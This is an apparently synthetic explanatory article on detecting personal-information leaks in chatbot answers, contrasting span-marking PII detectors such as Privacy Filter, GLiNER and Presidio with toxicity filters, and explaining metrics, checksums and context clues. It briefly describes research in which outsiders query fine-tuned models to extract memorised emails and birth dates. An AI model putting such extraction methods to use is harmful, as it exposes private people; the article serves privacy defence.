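# Detecting personal information leaks in chatbot answers, and how this differs from toxicity filtering

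## Personal information in chatbot answers and the two kinds of filter

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that can identify a person, either on its own, like a passport number, or in combination with other facts, like a birth date, postcode and job. Chatbots sometimes include PII in their answers. For example, a user who asks how to contact a shop might get a stranger's mobile number, and one who asks about a neighbour might get a street address. Companies that run chatbots can check each answer with separate software before the user sees it. This software could be a PII detector, which finds personal information in a text and usually marks where it is, or a toxicity filter, which scores a text for abuse, hate, threats and similar content.

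A toxicity filter mostly does not detect leaks of personal information, because its makers trained it to recognise toxic language. An operator that already runs one may assume it covers privacy too, since toxicity and privacy filters both read the same answer at the same moment, and an alarm from either can lead the operator to block the reply.

### What counts as personal information, and what counts as a leak

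One definition of *personally identifiable information* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, "either alone or when combined with other personal or identifying information". Its examples of identifying data are names, social security numbers and biometric records. It also lists date and place of birth and mother's maiden name as facts that can help identify someone when combined with other information. Another definition in the glossary, written for the records of government agencies, also includes medical, educational, financial and employment information if someone can link it to an individual.

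*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes direct identifiers, which are enough on their own to re-identify a person, from quasi-identifiers, which can do so only in combination. Gender, birth date and postal code are quasi-identifiers, but together they single out between 63 and 87% of the US population, according to an estimate cited in the paper. A chatbot's answer can therefore identify someone without containing a name, phone number or account number.

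The line between direct identifiers and other personal information is less clear than the terms suggest. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, give social security and passport numbers as examples of direct identifiers, and each of these belongs to one person. Lukas and colleagues also count names, but people often share a name. The journalist Matt Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, describes asking ChatGPT for a Californian phone number under his own name and getting one that belonged to a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles. For this sort of reason, guidance from the White House budget office, reproduced on the archived government page *Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, doesn't tie PII to any single category of information and tells agencies to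 assess the risk of identification case by case. Software that checks millions of answers, however, has to work from something closer to a fixed list.

A PII leak is an answer that discloses a real person's information to someone who should not receive it. A chatbot that repeats a user's own phone number while filling in a form has not leaked PII, even though its answer contains some. The same is true of an answer that gives the address of a character in a short story or the switchboard number of a hospital. Finding a number or address is a separate task from deciding whether disclosing it was improper, which depends on who is asking and whose information it is.

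### How personal information gets into an answer

In August 2026, an angry customer of an online pharmacy wrote on WhatsApp to Fernando, a Spanish engineer with no connection to any pharmacy, to demand a refund. She sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, gave his private number as the pharmacy's WhatsApp contact. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), published in the newspaper La Nación, reports that Fernando received at least eight such messages or calls between August and October, including from people who wanted a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes or a car wash. Where he could confirm the source of the number, it was mostly Gemini Flash, but a man looking for work as a cook had got it from ChatGPT.

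One woman who believed she was writing to a clinic sent Fernando a question about an intimate medical treatment, with her name and profile photo attached, so the chatbot's error exposed her as well as him. The chatbot's answers, as Pérez Colomé describes them, presented the number as a business contact, so neither a reader nor a program could tell from such an answer that the number belonged to a private person.

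It is unclear how Fernando's number got into those answers, and he came to doubt that a model would invent it so often. Personal information can generally get into an answer by four routes.

The model may have memorised the information from its training text. Language models learn by predicting text, and they can store some passages closely enough to reproduce them. Early studies showed this on models that are now very old. Lukas and colleagues further trained versions of GPT-2 on court cases, corporate emails and reviews of healthcare facilities, then recovered names and other personal details by querying the models. They also tried training with differential privacy, which limits how much a model can learn from any single record. This reduced the leakage, but about 3% of the PII (personally identifiable information) sequences still leaked.

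More recent work studies a setting closer to commercial practice, in which a company trains a model further on conversations with its users. Furukawa and Oprea built medical and legal conversations containing synthetic personal details and tested whether an outsider who knew a person's name could recover that person's email address, city or date of birth from the trained model. Knowing even a little more about the person, such as their symptoms or legal dispute, substantially raised the success rate. The outsider could also see the probabilities the model assigned to each word, which ordinary chat users cannot, so the result is stronger evidence that the model contains the information than that the information will appear in everyday answers.

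Personal information can also reach an answer through retrieval. Many chatbots search the web or a company's files while composing an answer, and they can use whatever the search returns. This seems to have happened in Novak's test. ChatGPT gave him a real phone number that he had used for many years and a former home address. He traced both to a PDF of a public-records request that he had sent to a US agency in 2016. The document was public, but hardly anyone would have come across it. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all refused to give his number, though Perplexity readily supplied his user name on the messaging service Signal. Models' own refusals therefore vary by product and by type of contact detail, which is one argument for a separate check.

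Information can also come from text that the operator or the chatbot itself has added to the model's input. A system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, might include a staff member's direct line for emergencies. Some chatbots also store information about their users across conversations; Furukawa and Oprea name ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. A home address mentioned in one conversation can then reappear in an answer months later, perhaps in an email that the user has asked the chatbot to draft to a stranger.

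The last way personal information gets into an answer is through the conversation itself. People paste in letters, contracts and spreadsheets, and the chatbot repeats parts of them, which is usually what the user wants. A detector will therefore find a great deal of personal information in these answers that is not a leak.

All of these routes end in the finished answer, so a check at that point works whether a phone number came from training data or from a PDF. This is the main advantage of checking there. The disadvantage is that a program that reads only the answer cannot distinguish a phone number that the user typed two minutes ago from one in another customer's file.

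### What toxicity filters were for

The best-known toxicity filter is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 for website comment sections. Publishers such as the New York Times used it to sort comments for their moderators, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. On its product page, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Besides general toxicity, Perspective scores severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit content, but it has no score for personal data.

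Perspective takes a short piece of text and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each attribute. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) gives the most thorough account of how this worked in practice, based on a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool. The paper notes that Perspective scores text without the conversation around it, and scores only the first 501 characters. That is often enough for a newspaper comment, but a chatbot's answer can be several times longer, and its later paragraphs would not be scored unless the operator split the answer into pieces.

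Jigsaw scaled the toxicity scores against an artificial collection that was half toxic and half not, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of readers would object. Users have to choose their own cut-off, and many chose 0.7 with little justification. The scores also depend heavily on surface wording. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" was scored as toxic. In another test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an English insult scored 0.97 and the same insult in Hindi scored 0.10.

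Perspective moved from comment sections to chatbots because it was free, quick and already familiar. Among the papers in the review, 29 used it to remove toxic passages from training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models, often by scoring their output. For years, a good part of the published evidence that a model's output was "safe" consisted of low Perspective scores, which give some indication of rudeness but don't show whether the output contained anybody's address.

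Perspective is now in its last weeks. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the final day of service, offers no direct help with moving to a replacement, and says that demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. The alternatives that Hartmann and colleagues discuss include guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which label a text as safe or unsafe using a written policy that defines harm. A policy can mention privacy, so guard models are not limited to toxicity as Perspective is, but how well they apply a privacy rule needs to be tested.

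### Two answers, two filters

A PII detector marks the personal information in a text, whereas a toxicity filter scores the text for rudeness. *Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter* describes a model that marks exact stretches of characters, called spans, in eight categories: private names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, as well as account numbers and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's sample, a short business email, Privacy Filter replaces the sender's and recipient's names, an email address and a phone number with labels. It also replaces a product's launch date and a project file's reference number, neither of which obviously identifies anyone.

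Here are two invented chatbot answers. In the first, a user has asked where Helen Marsh lives. She is a private person who has not agreed to have her address shared. The chatbot replies, "Of course! Helen Marsh lives at 27 Tanner's Row, Eastbrook, the house with the green door. Have a lovely visit!" In the second, a user has asked for the second time how to reset a router, and the chatbot replies, "Only an idiot would need to ask that twice. Read the manual, you useless clown."

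The PII detector should mark Helen Marsh's name and street address in the answer. The toxicity filter should give the same answer a low score, because the reply is friendly and gives nobody in the conversation a reason to leave. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity concerns a comment's effect on the people taking part in a discussion, but the victim of a leak, like Marsh, is usually not one of them and may never learn of it.

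The toxicity filter should score the router answer high for insult, and the PII detector should return nothing, since the text contains no personal information.

Making the toxicity filter stricter would not help it detect a leaked address, because the address does not raise the toxicity score. If an operator lowered the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.3, the filter would mainly flag more answers that are a little rude or that mention a subject it associates with rudeness. Some answers should set off both filters, such as a threat that includes the target's address.

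The detector's alarm also does not prove that the answer is a leak. If Helen Marsh runs a guest house at 27 Tanner's Row and advertises it, the same answer is helpful.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Four measures describe how well either kind of filter works. To illustrate them, suppose an operator runs a PII detector on 100 answers. Twenty contain one private phone number each, and 80 contain no personal information.

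| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 answers with a phone number | 16 hits | 4 misses |
| 80 clean answers | 8 false alarms | 72 correctly passed |

Recall is the share of the items the detector should find that it does find, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, here 16 of 24, or about 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is about 73%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure than a plain average is, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean texts that the detector wrongly flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

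Precision depends on how common personal information is in the batch. With 800 clean answers instead of 80 and the same FPR, the detector would raise 80 false alarms alongside its 16 hits, and precision would fall to about 17%. Recall and FPR would stay the same. F1 is calculated without the clean answers that the detector correctly passed, so the FPR cannot be determined from F1 alone.

OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter has 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall on a public test collection called PII-Masking-300k, for an F1 of 96%. This means the program misses about two in every hundred personal items, and about six in every hundred items it marks are wrong. An overall figure can hide large differences between kinds of information. Lukas and colleagues cite an older program for clinical records that found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers.

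A detector's score also depends on whether one counts answers or individual pieces of personal information. In the invented batch, both counts gave the same result because each answer held at most one phone number. The reply about Helen Marsh, however, holds a name and an address. If a detector marks the name but misses the address, it scores a hit when counting by answer, but its recall is only 50% when counting by item. If the operator only masks what the detector marked, the user still gets the address.

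## Marking exact words versus scoring a whole answer

To mask Helen Marsh's address, an operator needs the character positions where it starts and ends, which PII detectors supply. A filter that returns one score for the whole answer lets the operator block the answer but not edit it. Both kinds of software often use the same sort of neural network, so they differ mostly in what the network outputs and how researchers count its mistakes.

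### A yes-or-no question about the whole text

Shieldstral (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), a small guard model based on a Mistral language model, treats every moderation task as a yes-or-no question. Its input consists of a fixed system message, an instruction that describes the setting and how strict to be, a query that states the question, and a document to check, which can be a user's prompt, a chatbot's answer or both. One of the paper's sample queries asks whether a response promotes physical violence. An operator worried about privacy could ask, "Does this response disclose a private person's home address?" and supply the Helen Marsh answer as the document.

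The model processes all of this in one pass. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they compute a raw score, or logit, for each token that could come next. Shieldstral needs only two logits, at the point where its reply would begin: z_yes for "yes" and z_no for "no". It turns them into a score between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 2.0 and z_no is 0.5, the score is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. The standard cut-off is 0.5, so Shieldstral would flag this text. Only the gap between the two logits matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the score unchanged. With a cut-off of 0.5, Shieldstral flags a text when z_yes is higher than z_no. If an operator wanted fewer alarms and raised the cut-off to 0.9, z_yes would have to exceed z_no by about 2.2.

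Every word of the answer can influence the two logits, but the score doesn't show which words did. It also doesn't show how much personal information the answer contains. An answer with a home address, a phone number and a birth date still gets a single score, and 0.99 does not mean more personal information than 0.6. An operator could score each sentence separately, but this would only identify the sentence containing the address, not the exact words. Scoring sentences separately could also separate "She lives at number 27" from the sentence that names her.

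In exchange, an operator can change the question without retraining the model. To make the model's answer depend on the question, Calvi and colleagues trained it on the same text paired with different questions. One such text urges somebody to set a building on fire while people sleep. The correct answer is "yes" if the question is about physical violence, but "no" if it is about a neighbouring category that the text doesn't fit. Their test categories include disclosure of PII and doxxing, which means publishing someone's details to expose them, so privacy questions are within the model's intended scope.

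### A tag for every token

OpenAI's Privacy Filter classifies each token separately. According to *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI first trained the model to generate text, then replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that classifies the tokens already there. It also changed the model's attention, the mechanism a network uses to interpret each token in light of the surrounding ones. Unlike a text generator, which can use only earlier tokens, Privacy Filter can also use later ones. This helps when someone writes a string of digits and only then says that it is their home landline.

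Attention in Privacy Filter covers 128 tokens on each side, or 257 including the token itself. The model has eight layers, and each can pass information another 128 tokens along, so a clue up to 1,024 tokens away could in principle have an effect. But recall fell with distance when OpenAI tested conversations in which a user announces that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. De Bourcy and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few cases like this.

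Each of the eight categories has four tags: begin, inside, end, and single, which marks an item one token long. These tags let the model separate two phone numbers in a row instead of treating them as one long number. A background tag covers everything else. That makes 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 classes, and the model computes a logit for each class at every token. Other detectors use the same scheme. *Meddies-PII* (2026) describes one for clinical text with nine categories and 37 classes.

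The table below shows the correct tags for an invented sentence, "Call Ben on 123 456 7890." Each word, group of digits and full stop counts as one token, though a real tokenizer might split the digits differently.

| Token | Tag |
|---|---|
| Call | background |
| Ben | single, private person |
| on | background |
| 123 | begin, private phone |
| 456 | inside, private phone |
| 7890 | end, private phone |
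| . | background |

From these tags, software can work out that the name occupies characters 6 to 8 and the phone number characters 13 to 24.

Choosing the likeliest tag for each token on its own can produce a sequence that makes no sense. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities to the phone number:

| Token | Begin | Inside | End | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
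| 456 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 7890 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Choosing the most likely tag for each token gives begin, background, end. The rules don't allow this sequence, because an item that has begun must continue or end at the next token, and an end tag must follow a begin or inside tag. Privacy Filter avoids such sequences with Viterbi decoding, a standard algorithm that finds the best-scoring sequence the rules allow. Three sequences are possible here. Begin, inside, end has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.288. Begin, end, background has 0.018, and background throughout has 0.01. The decoder picks begin, inside, end, which marks the whole number even though background was the most likely tag for its middle digits.

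The algorithm moves through the answer from left to right and, for each tag the current token could have, keeps only the best sequence ending in that tag. This avoids listing every possible sequence, which would be impractical with 33 classes and a long answer. Privacy Filter's decoder also adds a score for each step from one tag to the next. Six settings adjust these scores, for example to make it easier to start a span or harder to close one, so an operator can accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses.

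The decoder only guarantees that the tags fit together. When OpenAI broke a LinkedIn profile address across several lines, the model marked two fragments of it as people's names and missed the rest. Both spans followed the tagging rules, but the model should have marked the whole address as a single web address.

### Categories supplied with the text

Privacy Filter's categories are fixed, so a company that wants staff badge numbers as a separate category has to train the model further. *GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for named entity recognition (NER), the task of marking names of people, places and organisations in text. The GLiNER model instead takes the category names as part of its input. An operator types "person" and "phone number", and the model marks matching text.

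GLiNER processes the category names and the text together and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each category and each word. It then considers every stretch of up to 12 consecutive words as a possible item. For a stretch from word i to word j, a small network combines the vectors of those two words into a span vector S_ij. The match with category t, whose vector is q_t, is

φ(i, j, t) = σ(S_ij · q_t), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

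The dot product S_ij · q_t is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Shieldstral in effect applies the same function to the gap between its logits, but GLiNER applies it to every combination of span and category. "Call Ben on 123 456 7890." has seven units if the full stop counts as one, so it has 28 possible spans and, with two categories, 56 scores. A 200-word answer has 2,334 possible spans.

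The program discards every span that scores 0.5 or less. It then keeps the highest-scoring span, drops any that overlap it, and repeats with the rest. If "123 456 7890" scores 0.93 and "456 7890" scores 0.61, the program keeps only the full number. It doesn't need Viterbi decoding, because each span already has a beginning and an end. The original GLiNER limits spans to 12 words, so it can't mark a longer postal address as one item.

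GLiNER thus takes its task as words at run time, like Shieldstral, and returns positions, like Privacy Filter. Its successors include the model in *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which has 42 types of personal information. Users can type any category, but this is less useful than it seems, because Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), who compared 35 models in *RedactionBench*, found that GLiNER models did best with the category names used in their training. Hsu and Berlin (2026) also point out in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* that the usual design encodes the category descriptions again with every text, so a more careful description makes every check slower.

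Another method is to ask a large language model to list the personal information in an answer. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models returned strings without reliable positions, so the researchers searched for each string in the original text. Any string they couldn't find was left unmatched. If a model reformats "123 456 7890" as "123-456-7890", an exact search won't find the number, and it will stay unmasked.

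A single network can both judge a whole text and mark spans in it. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained one to classify a text's safety and mark its PII in the same pass. Only 108,702 of their 467,273 training examples had marked spans, because good span annotations are scarcer than labels for whole texts. The detector Hsu and Berlin built at Cisco uses one classifier to decide which of 12 categories are present anywhere in the input and another to score each token. It keeps a span only if the whole-text classifier has also flagged its category. Training the two classifiers together improved the recall of spans, and Hsu and Berlin think this is probably because noticing that a text contains a card number is easier than finding its exact edges. However, if the whole-text classifier misses a category, the detector discards every span in that category.

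### How much credit a half-marked phone number gets

Suppose a detector is given "Call Ben on 123 456 7890" and marks "Ben" and "123 456" but not "7890". Whether this is a good result depends on the scoring method.

| Measure | How it treats the result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text accuracy | The text contains PII and the detector raised an alarm | 100% |
| Token F1 | 3 of 4 personal tokens marked, nothing else marked | 86% |
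| Partial-overlap span F1 | Both items at least partly marked | 100% |
| Exact-span F1 | The name is right; the number is both a miss and a false alarm | 50% |

Whole-text accuracy is the share of texts that the filter correctly labels yes or no. It suits a model like Shieldstral, but when PII is rare, a filter that flags nothing still scores well. In the earlier batch of 100 answers, 20 of which contained a phone number, such a filter would have been 80% accurate.

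Token F1 gives credit for each correctly classified token, so long items count for more than short ones. In the example, precision is 100% and recall is 75%. If an answer contains a nine-token address and a one-token name, a detector that finds only the address has 90% token recall but misses half the items. The result also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparing two models this way can be unfair. Hsu and Berlin therefore match spans by character position.

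Exact-span F1, which most NER research uses, counts a span as correct only if its category, first character and last character are all right. It penalises the half-marked number twice, once for the wrong span "123 456" and once for missing the full number. That seems appropriate here, because the reader can still see four digits of Ben's number after masking. But it penalises a span that is too wide just as heavily. A detector that marked "on 123 456 7890" would get no credit, even though it would hide the whole number.

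In one sample output from Privacy Filter's model card, the marked address includes the full stop after "St", while in another it leaves the full stop out. Both versions hide the address, but an exact-match scorer would accept only one of them.

Minko and colleagues report a more extreme case. On their Russian test collection, two compact versions of their model scored 0.5% and 0.0% for addresses because they marked the city, street and flat separately, while the collection marked each address as one long span. Once the rest of the software had merged the fragments and matched up the labels, the scores rose to about 66% and 69%. The near-zero scores were therefore a poor measure of how many addresses a reader would have seen. But the same processing lowered the name score of their largest version from 83% to 52%.

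Published rankings of detectors can change with the rule for counting a match. Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. When any overlap with an item of the same type counted, Privacy Filter had an F1 of 0.512 and GLiNER had 0.320. When the boundaries had to match exactly, Privacy Filter fell to 0.171 and GLiNER only to 0.293. This may be partly because the test collection divides personal information into 51 types, so one of Privacy Filter's broad spans can cover several narrower items.

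Reports don't always make the scoring rule prominent. OpenAI's headline F1 of 96% for Privacy Filter is a token score, and the exact-span F1 on the same test is 92.6%. Its 98% recall means that it misses 2% of tokens, but the percentage of items it misses may be different. The gap between token and span scores is much wider on passwords and other credentials in computer code, at 84% for tokens and 62% for spans.

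Sometimes one comparison mixes two scoring rules. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) required an exact match from Privacy Filter but accepted any overlap from XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model. After fine-tuning on 500 examples, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher on one test, 0.888 to 0.855. The looser rule could account for a lead that small.

For a privacy check, partial credit is reasonable only if what remains visible is harmless. Brynjólfsson and colleagues propose R-Score, which gives equal weight to each item that must be removed, so long addresses don't dominate the score. The detector earns credit for the share of each item's characters that it covers, and false alarms lower the total. A partly masked number still gets some credit, though how much it reveals depends on which digits are left. Masking all but "123 456" in a ten-digit number leaves 10,000 possible numbers, while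 masking all but "7890" leaves a million.

If an answer mentions Helen Marsh four times and the detector marks only three, recall by mention is 75%, but anyone can still read her name. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) counts a person's name as protected only when the software has masked every mention of it. That is closer to what an operator wants to know. By the same logic, a whole answer is protected only when all the personal information in it is masked.

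### Ten items in one answer

Suppose a detector catches each item with probability 0.95, and that whether it catches one has no bearing on whether it catches the next. An answer with a single phone number then comes out clean 95% of the time. If an answer has ten items, the detector must catch all ten, and the probability of that is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

About four in ten such answers would still contain personal information after redaction. With 20 items, the chance of a clean answer falls to 36%. For 95% of ten-item answers to be clean, the detector would need about 99.5% recall on each item.

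Real misses aren't independent, which can make the share of clean answers higher or a little lower. Suppose each answer contains ten personal items and a detector has 95% recall. If it finds nothing in 5% of answers, perhaps those in a language it handles badly, and everything in the rest, 95% of the answers come out clean. If the misses are instead spread out so that no answer has more than one, half the answers contain a miss, because ten items at 95% recall average half a miss per answer. From recall alone, a reader can't tell where between 50% and 95% the share of clean answers falls.

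*Morpheus* (Rorris, Stanitsa and colleagues, 2026) tested its detector on 500 synthetic discharge notes in Greek hospitals' document formats. The notes contained 7,937 identifiers, or nearly 16 per note, and the detector removed 96.59% of them. If it missed identifiers independently of one another, about 58% of the notes (0.9659^15.9) would have had every identifier removed. The actual figure was 290 of the 500, also 58%.

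The match is closer than the assumption would justify, because the misses followed a pattern. Of the 271 identifiers that survived at least in part, 199 concerned a hospital, mostly the name or address in its letterhead. Only 52 notes kept anything linked to the patient, and none kept the patient's own full name, phone number or date of birth. Those 52 notes, about 10%, are a better measure of how exposed the patients were than the 42% of notes where any identifier survived at least in part.

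Running a second detector over the output helps only if it catches items the first one missed. If two detectors each had 95% recall and their misses were unrelated, together they would catch 99.75% of items, and 97.5% of ten-item answers would have no missed items. Rorris and colleagues added a final check, which flagged 2 of the 271 remaining items. It looks for recognisable patterns, such as those of phone numbers, and hospital names don't have one.

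*LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) mainly measures this kind of failure, as the share of pages on which a system misses at least one identifier. It uses 500 images of business documents with an average of 24 marked items each. Letting GPT-5.5 inspect the pages with a coding tool raised its F1 for locating items from 0.09 to 0.25, but it still missed at least one name, contact detail or reference number on 96.8% of the pages that had any. These figures are too pessimistic for chatbot answers, because finding a word's exact position is much harder in a scan than in plain text, and the page-level measure counts an item as missed even if the system covered it but gave it the wrong category. The measure would be easy to adapt to chatbots, as the share of answers that still contain any personal information after masking.

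A toxicity filter that blocks abusive answers is more likely to catch an answer with several abusive passages. If a filter recognises each passage with probability 0.6, independently of the others, it will recognise at least one of three with probability 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%. This is only a rough picture because real filters score the text as a whole, but one clearly abusive sentence is often enough to justify blocking the whole answer. A PII detector has the same advantage if the operator blocks every answer in which it finds something. With ten items and 95% recall on each, again assuming independence, the chance that it misses all of them is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

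## Finding phone numbers, email addresses and account numbers

Email addresses are easy to find because they follow a known format. Phone and account numbers also follow known formats, but they are harder to identify because the same nine digits could be a passport number, a bank account number or an order reference. To tell them apart, a detector can check the string's format, run a checksum if that kind of number has one, and check the nearby words.

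### Matching the form

Presidio is a widely used open-source PII detector that Microsoft originally developed. For most identifiers it uses regular expressions, which are descriptions of what a string looks like. A simple one for US zip codes matches any five digits, optionally followed by a hyphen and four more.

A regular expression for email addresses matches letters, digits or dots, followed by an @ sign and a domain name containing a dot. Hardly anything else in ordinary writing has this form, so a match is nearly always an email address, whatever the rest of the sentence is about. But a match doesn't show whether the address belongs to a private person or a shop's help desk.

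A nine-digit number alone doesn't show what kind of identifier it is. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* gives nine digits as the format of both US social security numbers and US passport numbers, and 8 to 17 digits as a possible US bank account number. Australian bank account numbers have 6 to 10 digits, according to Microsoft's *Sensitive information types in Exchange Server*. The string 123456789 therefore fits at least four kinds of identifier, as well as any parcel or invoice number of the same length. Social security numbers used to be a little easier to recognise. According to Microsoft's *U.S. social security number (SSN)*, certain parts of those issued before mid-2011 had to fall within certain ranges, so software could rule out some strings.

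Some operators use only pattern matching. DataRobot, a company that sells AI software, offers a test that searches a chatbot's answer for email addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers, card numbers and IP addresses, and fails the answer if it finds any. In its documentation, DataRobot says this is faster, cheaper and more reliable than asking a language model for identifiers with a fixed structure, but warns that the test will miss free-form names and addresses. The test also cannot make exceptions, so an answer that correctly gives a hospital's switchboard number would fail.

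### Checksums

Some numbers contain a built-in test. The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which the issuer chooses so that the whole number passes the Luhn algorithm, a calculation that Hans Peter Luhn of IBM patented in 1960. Scientific American's *The Math Trick Hidden in Your Credit Card Number* sets out the steps. Here they are for 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that programmers use to test payment systems:

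1. Set aside the last digit. This leaves a 4 followed by fourteen 1s.
2. Starting with the rightmost remaining digit, double every other one. Seven of the 1s become 2s and the 4 becomes an 8, while the other seven 1s stay as they are.
3. Add up the digits: 7 × 2 + 8 + 7 = 29. If doubling had produced a two-digit number, such as 14, its digits would count separately, as 1 + 4.
4. Add the check digit: 29 + 1 = 30. This is a multiple of 10, so the number passes.

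If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. The check catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, except 09 for 90 or 90 for 09.

For any first 15 digits, only one check digit is valid, so a random 16-digit string has a one in ten chance of passing. A checksum therefore removes about 90% of the false alarms that unrelated numbers of the right length would cause. The other 10% can be a nuisance on a website that handles many 16-digit order numbers. Passing also doesn't prove that a bank issued the card.

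Requiring a checksum can also cause misses. Luhn's method is meant to catch typing errors, such as a wrong digit in a card number entered on a checkout page. If a chatbot repeats a stranger's 16-digit card number with one digit wrong, a detector that requires a valid checksum would ignore it, even though the reader now has 15 correct digits. The real number is one of only 16 candidates, because each position has exactly one replacement digit that makes the number pass.

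Hsu and Berlin therefore told their labelling model to accept anything the text presents as a card number, even if it fails the checksum. They point out that validity rules differ between countries and change over time, and that an operator may also want to see partly masked numbers. Software can still run the checksum afterwards.

Many identifiers have no checksum. Presidio uses checksums for British NHS numbers, Spanish tax numbers and international bank account numbers. It detects US social security, passport, driver's licence and bank account numbers using only their pattern and the nearby words.

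### Nearby words

Microsoft's *Example 6* uses the sentence "My zip code is 90210" to show how Presidio takes context into account. Presidio gives every match a confidence score between 0 and 1. The example sets the score for a zip code match at only 0.01, because any five digits fit the pattern. The programmer supplies a list of context words, here "zip" and "zipcode". If one of them appears near the match, Presidio adds 0.35 to the score, and raises the result to 0.4 if it is still below that. In this sentence, the word "zip" raises the score from 0.01 to 0.4.

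Punctuation can also affect the score. US taxpayer numbers for people who can't get a social security number have nine digits, start with 9 and allow only certain values for the fourth and fifth digits. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* lists different starting scores for these numbers depending on their spacing. The last column below adds the standard boost for a context word.

| Number as written | Score from form alone | Score with "taxpayer" nearby |
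|---|---|---|
| 900-70-0000 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 900700000 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 900-700000 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

With a minimum score of 0.6, Presidio would report the first two numbers if "taxpayer" appeared nearby, and none otherwise. The default minimum is 0, so Presidio reports even the weakest match unless the operator changes this setting.

Context words can mislead a detector. Presidio's list for taxpayer numbers includes "tax" and "individual", so a nine-digit order number could get a higher confidence score because the same line mentions sales tax.

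Presidio checks card numbers against a pattern and a checksum but doesn't use context words. It would therefore flag "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", which Hsu and Berlin give as an example of text that a detector should not flag. Microsoft's rules for preventing sensitive data from leaving a company's systems are more cautious. According to *Credit card number*, a match that passes the checksum is low confidence on its own, but high confidence if a card-related keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters.

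In a conversation, the most useful word for identifying a number is often in the user's question. If a user asks for Ben's mobile number and the chatbot replies with only digits, the answer lacks context words such as "mobile". Presidio lets the calling program pass in extra context words, so an operator could supply words from the question along with the answer.

### How much Privacy Filter depends on clues

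Neural detectors learn which surrounding words matter by training on examples, so nobody has to list those words. de Bourcy and colleagues measured how much OpenAI's Privacy Filter relies on such clues. They had GPT models write short English examples in which the clue came immediately before the personal information (1,181 examples), immediately after it (1,179) or was missing (1,200). For instance, one number appeared after "This is my home landline number", before "is my home landline number", and by itself. The table shows recall.

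| Kind of information | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| All eight categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

Detectors hardly need clues from the surrounding text to find email addresses, which have a recognizable form, but they rely heavily on such clues for phone numbers and dates. The low scores without clues are partly unavoidable, since a person couldn't tell whether a date on its own was somebody's birthday or the day a shop opened.

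The "clue after" results are more worrying, because those sentences are clear to a human reader. Privacy Filter can use the text on both sides of a number, but it missed 43% of phone numbers when the clue came after the number. Perhaps its training data mostly had the label first, as forms and email signatures do. A chatbot could easily write "442 222 47571 is the best number to reach her on", so the 0.919 figure may not apply to every answer that includes a clue.

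Recall for account numbers stayed fairly high without a clue, but precision fell from 0.894 when the clue came first to 0.750 when there was none. The model may be treating long strings of digits as account numbers by default. If so, some of the phone numbers counted as misses in the table were mislabeled as account numbers, and a program that masks everything labeled would have hidden them.

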